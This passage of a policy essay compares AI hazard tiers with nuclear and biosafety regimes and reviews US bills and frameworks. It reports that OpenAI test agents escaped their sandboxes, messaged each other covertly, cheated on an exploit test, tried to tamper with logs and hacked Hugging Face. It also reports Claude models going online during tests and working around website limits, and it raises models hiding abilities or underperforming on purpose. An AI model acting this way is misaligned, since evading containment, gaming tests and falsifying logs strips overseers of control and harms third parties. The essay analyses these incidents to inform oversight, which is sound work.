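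In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed spreading the duties more widely. Governments would require developers, services that run models for others, businesses that build on models, and users to secure the systems they control. This would cover some uses of published weights, because a large hosting service is easier to find than a file, but not people who run a model on their own machines. OpenAI has an obvious interest in sharing the responsibility.

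### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and relied on sandboxes to contain them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models communicated through unauthorised channels, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

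A research model that OpenAI had never meant to release was mainly responsible. Its agents (copies of the model working on separate tasks) were largely trying to cheat. The test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

OpenAI missed several warnings. Agents left their first known message for other agents on 12 May, and one of the company's teams noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff unintentionally erased the messages when they repaired the affected system, and the tests resumed before the staff in charge understood what the agents had been doing. The agents soon began communicating again, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's security alarm did not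 go off until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that the company had not known what its agents were doing.

OpenAI already had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This probably overstates how much warning the software would have given at the time, because OpenAI has since improved it using what it learned from the incident. Even so, the monitoring failure resembles the one at Y-12, where a camera had been broken for months.

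Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated the agents' behaviour. They worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reprints the start of their report. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports their findings that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their answers, and also tried to tamper with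 logs.

This extra work was pointless because OpenAI's scoring system did not include the check that worried them. Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop others from transferring private data. A tester who had watched only one agent could easily have concluded that the model was harmless.

OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, so most of what is known about the earlier warnings and the later attack on OpenAI's own network comes from the company.

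### When many agents add up to more than one

OpenAI found that the agents had pooled their work and computing power, which amplified their capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". Companies usually assign tiers to single models, so a tier that is right for one agent could be too low for a thousand working together.

Regulators of radioactive sources use the sum of fractions for this kind of problem, but abilities don't add up as neatly as radioactivity. Suppose a break-in takes five steps and each agent has a 10% chance of working out each step. One agent gets through all five once in 100,000 attempts. If 1,000 agents work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is

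$$1-(1-0.1^5)^{1000} \approx 1\%$$

If they share every step that anyone solves, the chance becomes

$$(1-0.9^{1000})^5 \approx 100\%$$

The numbers are invented. Both groups contain the same agents, so any rule that simply added them up would give the same total for each. The groups differ only in whether their agents can communicate.

Two other nuclear rules are therefore more useful than the arithmetic. The NRC adds radioactive sources together if someone could reach them all by breaking through one barrier, and the Department of Energy classifies two buildings separately only if an accident in one could not spread to the other. OpenAI's agents had separate sandboxes but shared some infrastructure, much as the two laboratories at Pirbright shared a drain. A regulator could require developers to treat agents as one system unless they can show that the agents are isolated. It could also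 require them to test a group of agents as large as the one they plan to run.

That would not cover an attacker who combines models from several companies. Each model might be in a low tier, and no single developer would know about the combination.

### Models that work against their own containment

Nuclear security specialists have more experience than biosafety specialists with intelligent opponents, including insiders, because viruses don't search for weaknesses in a laboratory's containment. Category I nuclear sites test their guards against mock attackers. OpenAI now similarly has its strongest models attack its containment. The models have found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

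These exercises have to be repeated more often than their nuclear equivalents because a sandbox that contained the last model may not contain the next one. A maintained air filter, by contrast, will stop the same virus from one year to the next. If the model doing the testing is untrustworthy, it might also hide some of what it finds, a problem that mock attackers at a nuclear plant rarely pose.

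OpenAI changed its containment in stages after the July break-in. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold. It also began to require monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, whenever it trains or tests them with tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

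On 23 October OpenAI cut off internet access during frontier training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) attributes the decision to the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. In November OpenAI described an automatic stop for any training job in which monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a research job to stop, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). In July, however, the main delay was in detecting that something needed to be stopped.

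Anthropic's failures had a simpler cause, which was a badly configured test environment. The company searched 481 million transcripts and found four cases in which models had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it was online. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. The same outside partner had built all the tests involved. Biosafety rules address this kind of mistake by requiring BSL-3 laboratories to prove regularly that their containment works, and checking that a sandbox is offline should be much easier than testing a ventilation system.

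Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets online. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October, after finding that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites.

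Keeping a model offline is the closest thing in AI to a sealed laboratory, and it would have made the July break-in much harder. But many customers want agents that can use the internet, so the developer eventually has to give the model access. This is like moving a sample from BSL-3 to BSL-2, and the evidence for doing so comes from an artificial environment that may differ from the real one in ways the model can detect.

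OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It concedes that the safety arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents besides the Hugging Face one, across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to learn more from these failures by logging them systematically, as American laboratories must do with releases of select agents, and by investigating the worst ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out these investigations or at least review them.

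## Proposals for government-set AI hazard levels

AI companies still mostly decide for themselves which of their models are dangerous and how well to contain them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026, proposes that the federal government decide which models are dangerous and place examiners inside the companies to check the safeguards. Its hazard scale is modeled on the Department of Energy's hazard categories and the biosafety levels.

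### What the November framework borrows

Several agencies would write the scale together, including NIST (the federal institute for technical standards), DOE's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. They would have six months to publish the levels, the safeguards each one requires and a plan for putting them into practice. Set against the five parts of a tiered regime, the plan looks like this:

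| Part | What the framework provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What to classify | AI models | Groups of agents, and models that gain new tools |
| The test | Levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, checked against real incidents | How to measure any of these, and whether a model's own safeguards count |
| Requirements | Safeguards for each level | What they are, and how many levels there would be |
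| Doubtful cases | Nothing | Who decides, and which level applies in the meantime |
| Change over time | Nothing | Moving a model up or down, revising the scale, appeals |

The framework describes nuclear hazard categories as each having their own required safeguards. That description fits the NRC's Categories I to III well but fits DOE's hazard categories poorly. DOE's categories mainly determine how much safety analysis a contractor must do, and the contractor then proposes controls for DOE to approve. If the agencies copied DOE faithfully, AI developers would continue to write many of their own rules, subject to approval.

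The comparison to biosafety levels is also imprecise. Laboratory staff choose a biosafety level for a piece of work, whereas the framework would assign levels to models, which makes its levels more like risk groups. The framework also uses "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably. The difference matters because DOE ignores safeguards when it sets a category. A scale that followed DOE would rate a model as if someone had removed its refusals, and many more models would end up near the top.

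The idea for the examiners comes from federal supervision of large banks and nuclear power plants. They would work at the companies while models were being built, with full access to facilities and models, and would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions. The break-in at Y-12, where federal officials had relied on the contractors' own assessments, is a good argument for having them. But the framework gives examiners no stated power to block a release. Its penalties, which appear in a part about AI for the military, are for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly disregard warning signs or misrepresent their systems.

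### Borderline models, downgrading and appeals

Leaving the empty rows in the table for officials to fill in later could delay corrections to the scale. A similar gap in NIH's 1976 recombinant DNA rules helped delay their first revision. A scale that agencies write in six months will contain mistakes, and how they correct it could easily matter more than what the first version contains.

Borderline models need a provisional level. The scientists at Asilomar started with strict rules and expected to relax them, an approach that suits cases where setting the level too low would be much worse than setting it too high. Examiners who already work at the company could set the provisional level within days, and the agencies could take longer to decide the final one.

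A model can also become less dangerous without changing. If it is good at finding security flaws, it poses less of a threat once people have fixed the flaws it can find. The exclusion of weakened strains from the select agent rules is a precedent for downgrading. An AI developer could likewise apply with evidence, and lose the exemption on retraining the model. (This would not work for published weights, because the person who retrains them may be a stranger.)

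Developers would probably soon appeal their models' levels, because a top-level rating could cost them a great deal of money. American courts can generally review an agency's final decisions, but a lawsuit may outlast the model's commercial life, and judges are not well qualified to interpret a virology test. A faster technical appeal would help, and it should also be open to examiners and outside scientists who think a level is too low.

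### The bills in Congress

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act the same week. Hashim and colleagues compare the two with the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan had recently revised. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

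| Proposal | Who sets the safety standards | Who checks | How the government can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| November framework | Federal agencies jointly | Federal examiners inside companies | No stated power |
| MONITOR | Government | Independent verification organisations | By refusing approval, which every release needs |
| SAFE AI | Government | Government evaluators inside companies | By blocking a release or issuing an emergency order |
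| FRONTIER | No binding federal standards | Independent verification organisations | By blocking a dangerous model |

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, MONITOR and SAFE AI sort models into two tiers, those the government will allow developers to release and those it won't. A single boundary leaves less to measure than several would, but because release depends on it, developers have a strong incentive to dispute it. The government would write the standards, so it could still make them stricter as the danger rises.

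The draft SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company uses a model internally as well as before it releases one. Even that might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. A provision that comes closer to addressing that case would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and limit how fast capabilities grow. Nuclear rules have no obvious equivalent to the limits on growth, because a company's category depends on how much material it holds, not how quickly it acquired it. In AI, the limits would give testers the time they need to find out what one model can do before the next one arrives.

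Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's biggest problem. The power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately, so for more than a year the government could halt a model without having published the standards it was supposed to meet.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "strong government oversight and due process", and due process could well include an appeal. It limits the emergency power to models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Beyer was still asking experts for advice on the text in November, so there is time to add a procedure for borderline models.

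Other bills grade something besides the model, such as the official response to a threat. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* describes a graded response in which regulators could throttle a model's capabilities, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down. Nobody would have to classify the model beforehand. But this approach only works if somebody notices the threat, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice that its agents were inside Hugging Face.

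The July version of Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) set its threshold by the scale of harm. It defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the government would license the organisations that check developers, but not the models themselves. In nuclear practice, by contrast, the regulator licenses the company that holds the material.

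### What a public scale could improve

In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria" (ARI, 2026). If that is right, the United States already has a tier of forbidden models, and developers can't look up what puts a model in it. With a published scale, developers would at least know what to fix, and courts could compare a company's conduct with the scale when deciding who is liable for harm.

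The companies' own scales differ, even in the baselines they use to measure how much a model helps novices. A common scale would let a customer or a regulator compare two models, if the agencies could agree on one. Institute for Security and Technology staff doubt that agreement would come quickly. The voluntary commitments, state laws and European code that a federal scheme might build on use different definitions, thresholds and reporting formats, so reconciling them would itself be a large job.

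The demand for outside checks is widely shared. In September, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding government-set standards and mandatory independent audits. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and noted that the biggest companies were themselves asking for regulation.

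People disagree more about who should do the checking. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the government lacks access to the models, the latest methods and the developers' talent. But it also notes that with only about five frontier developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The July FRONTIER text would have had each very large developer retain its own assessor, and an assessor who depends on a handful of clients may hesitate to fail one. Government inspectors can have conflicts of interest too, as Defra did at Pirbright.

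A public scale could also help every developer plan, as the prospect of reaching ASL-3 seems to have helped Anthropic. However, agencies would have to write requirements for levels that no model has reached, which Anthropic gave up trying to do. If the top level required security that nobody can yet provide, it would effectively ban the models assigned to it. A ban might be the right policy for some models, as the government thinks it is for some virus experiments, but Congress should know before it votes that the scale would include one.

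### Whether anyone can measure the levels

The objection that AI hazards have no agreed measures was first made against OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law, and it applies at least as much to the November framework. The framework would include loss of control in its levels, but there is no accepted way to measure it. AI that improves itself has no accepted measure either, and the Institute for Security and Technology argues that a duty to monitor something "the field cannot yet define" binds nobody. The institute does accept that a law limited to a few severe dangers should in principle be easier to administer than a broad one.

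Even defining an incident is hard. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later the definition of those incidents was still not settled. The agencies responsible for an AI scale would have six months to define something much vaguer. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) also warns that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing systems.

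Nobody can calculate a threshold for an AI model the way DOE can for each radioactive substance, because the amount of harm per unit of ability is unknown and the number of people who would try to misuse the model can change suddenly. An official table of AI levels could therefore look just like DOE's without any calculation behind it. Critics who object to the nuclear comparison because AI is intangible software seem to be right on this point.

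Biosafety answers this objection better than nuclear safety does. The containment levels agreed at Asilomar were based on rough estimates but were still useful, partly because everyone treated them as temporary. But biologists could consult specialists in infection, whereas people usually have only a few months' experience with a frontier model.

Martin and Kelly (2026) offer a different reply in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*. They argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. An examiner can check whether a sandbox is offline, or how many people can copy the weights, without knowing how capable the model is. Such rules avoid much of the measurement problem, but they don't show which models need them. A regulator who relied on them alone would have to abandon the graded approach and apply the same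 rules to every frontier model.

Congress could instead fund testing before it sets standards. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, in the text on Congress.wiki, would create a testing programme and have officials use the results to recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* adds that DOE would also develop "containment protocols" and draw up options as drastic as nationalisation in case tests suggested that superintelligence was likely. NIH also used evidence to guide its recombinant DNA rules, but it already had strict rules in force while it gathered that evidence.

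The November framework proposes testing the levels against real incidents. This is a useful minimum, since a scale that put the models behind the Hugging Face break-in near the bottom would obviously be wrong. But there have been few serious incidents, and most of the known ones involve computer systems, so a scale could fit all of them and still badly misjudge biological hazards.

### Slow rules, costs and false precision

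The timetable is also optimistic. The 2026 policy on dangerous pathogen research was due in 120 days and took 14 months. Anthropic has been rewriting its thresholds so often that a federal level that took 14 months to set could be obsolete before anyone had to comply with it.

Much of the delay has a purpose. The Administrative Procedure Act requires American agencies to publish most binding rules in draft, consider public comments and give reasons for changes. The Institute for Security and Technology defends this process because an agency that can revise its standards at will is open to constant influence from the companies that understand the technology best. Predictable rules also let companies plan.

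Biosafety practice offers a possible compromise. The BMBL is advisory, so its editors can update it freely, and a state or a funder can then make it compulsory. Congress could similarly put the duty to meet each level in law and leave the tests to guidance. But because the tests determine the level, an agency could move a model to a different level by editing a document that nobody had a formal chance to contest. This makes an appeal procedure more important.

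The Institute for Security and Technology compares the cost of audits and compulsory tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier tier. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, says the bill would spare smaller firms by covering only developers with large research budgets. That would protect most start-ups, but costs would still jump suddenly at the boundary. Nuclear companies face a similar jump between Category II and Category I, so they have the same reason to stay just below Category I.

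In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) worries more about fifty sets of rules than about one, and wants a federal law that overrides state laws. None of the three bills would displace stronger state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that if Congress overrides state laws before federal testing methods exist, there may be a period with no working rules. A common scale might reduce the conflict, because a state could adopt the federal levels and attach stricter safeguards to them. Customers would then know what "level 3" meant in each state, even if its safeguards differed.

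A numbered level can also make a model's hazard seem better understood than it is. As an invented example, suppose that a test scores models from 0 to 100, that models are spread evenly over that range, and that random errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. With four equal levels, about 12% of models would be placed in the wrong one, compared with about 35% with ten equal levels. This is a reason to have few levels, as the IAEA concluded about radioactive sources. Having fewer levels does not help when a model underperforms on purpose, because its score can be too low by any amount.

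### Fixed rules or safety cases

Even if agencies agreed on the levels, they would still have to decide what each level requires of developers. The November framework favours a list of safeguards for each level. Some senators have considered something closer to a safety case. In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that they were debating a "duty of care", which would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The July FRONTIER text also depended on judgement, since an assessor would decide whether a developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards achieved "acceptable levels" of protection against catastrophe.

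A list of requirements is quick to check and treats every company alike. It would also catch the simple failures behind several recent incidents, such as a test environment that was online by mistake or monitoring software that nobody had switched on. But a list can have gaps, as the rules on liquid waste at Pirbright did. A safety case for the whole site would have had to explain why the drains were safe, which might have led someone to inspect the pipe.

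The problem with a safety case is that the developer writes it. A reviewer needs nearly as much expertise as the developer to find the weak step, and the two can agree on any meaning of "acceptable." The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar problem in OpenAI's blueprint. Annual auditors would check whether a company followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified. The institute recommends that companies file an unredacted copy with a regulator and that someone have the authority to settle disputes over what they withhold.

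Experience in other fields can support either side. WHO, and to some extent the NRC, began with fixed requirements and moved towards tailored ones after decades of experience showed where the fixed ones were clumsy. That suggests starting AI regulation with lists, but Schuett and colleagues would start with broad principles. The disagreement comes down to whether an inexperienced regulator would be worse at writing a sensible list or at noticing that a well-written argument is wrong. Embedded examiners could make the regulator less likely to miss a wrong argument by supplying the close oversight that principles depend on.

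Congress could combine methods, as DOE does in using a fixed test for a facility's category and an argument about its controls. For AI, lists could cover the safeguards that people already know how to inspect, while safety cases could cover questions that can't yet be settled with a list, such as whether a model is hiding an ability.

The choice should also depend on how easily people can undo a mistake. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies gaps in regulation that include safety evidence before release and a power to stop, and it lists stronger safeguards for irreversible releases as a separate gap. A regulator can recover from accepting a bad safety case for a hosted model but not for published weights, so the argument for a fixed rule is much stronger when the rule forbids publishing weights above a certain level.
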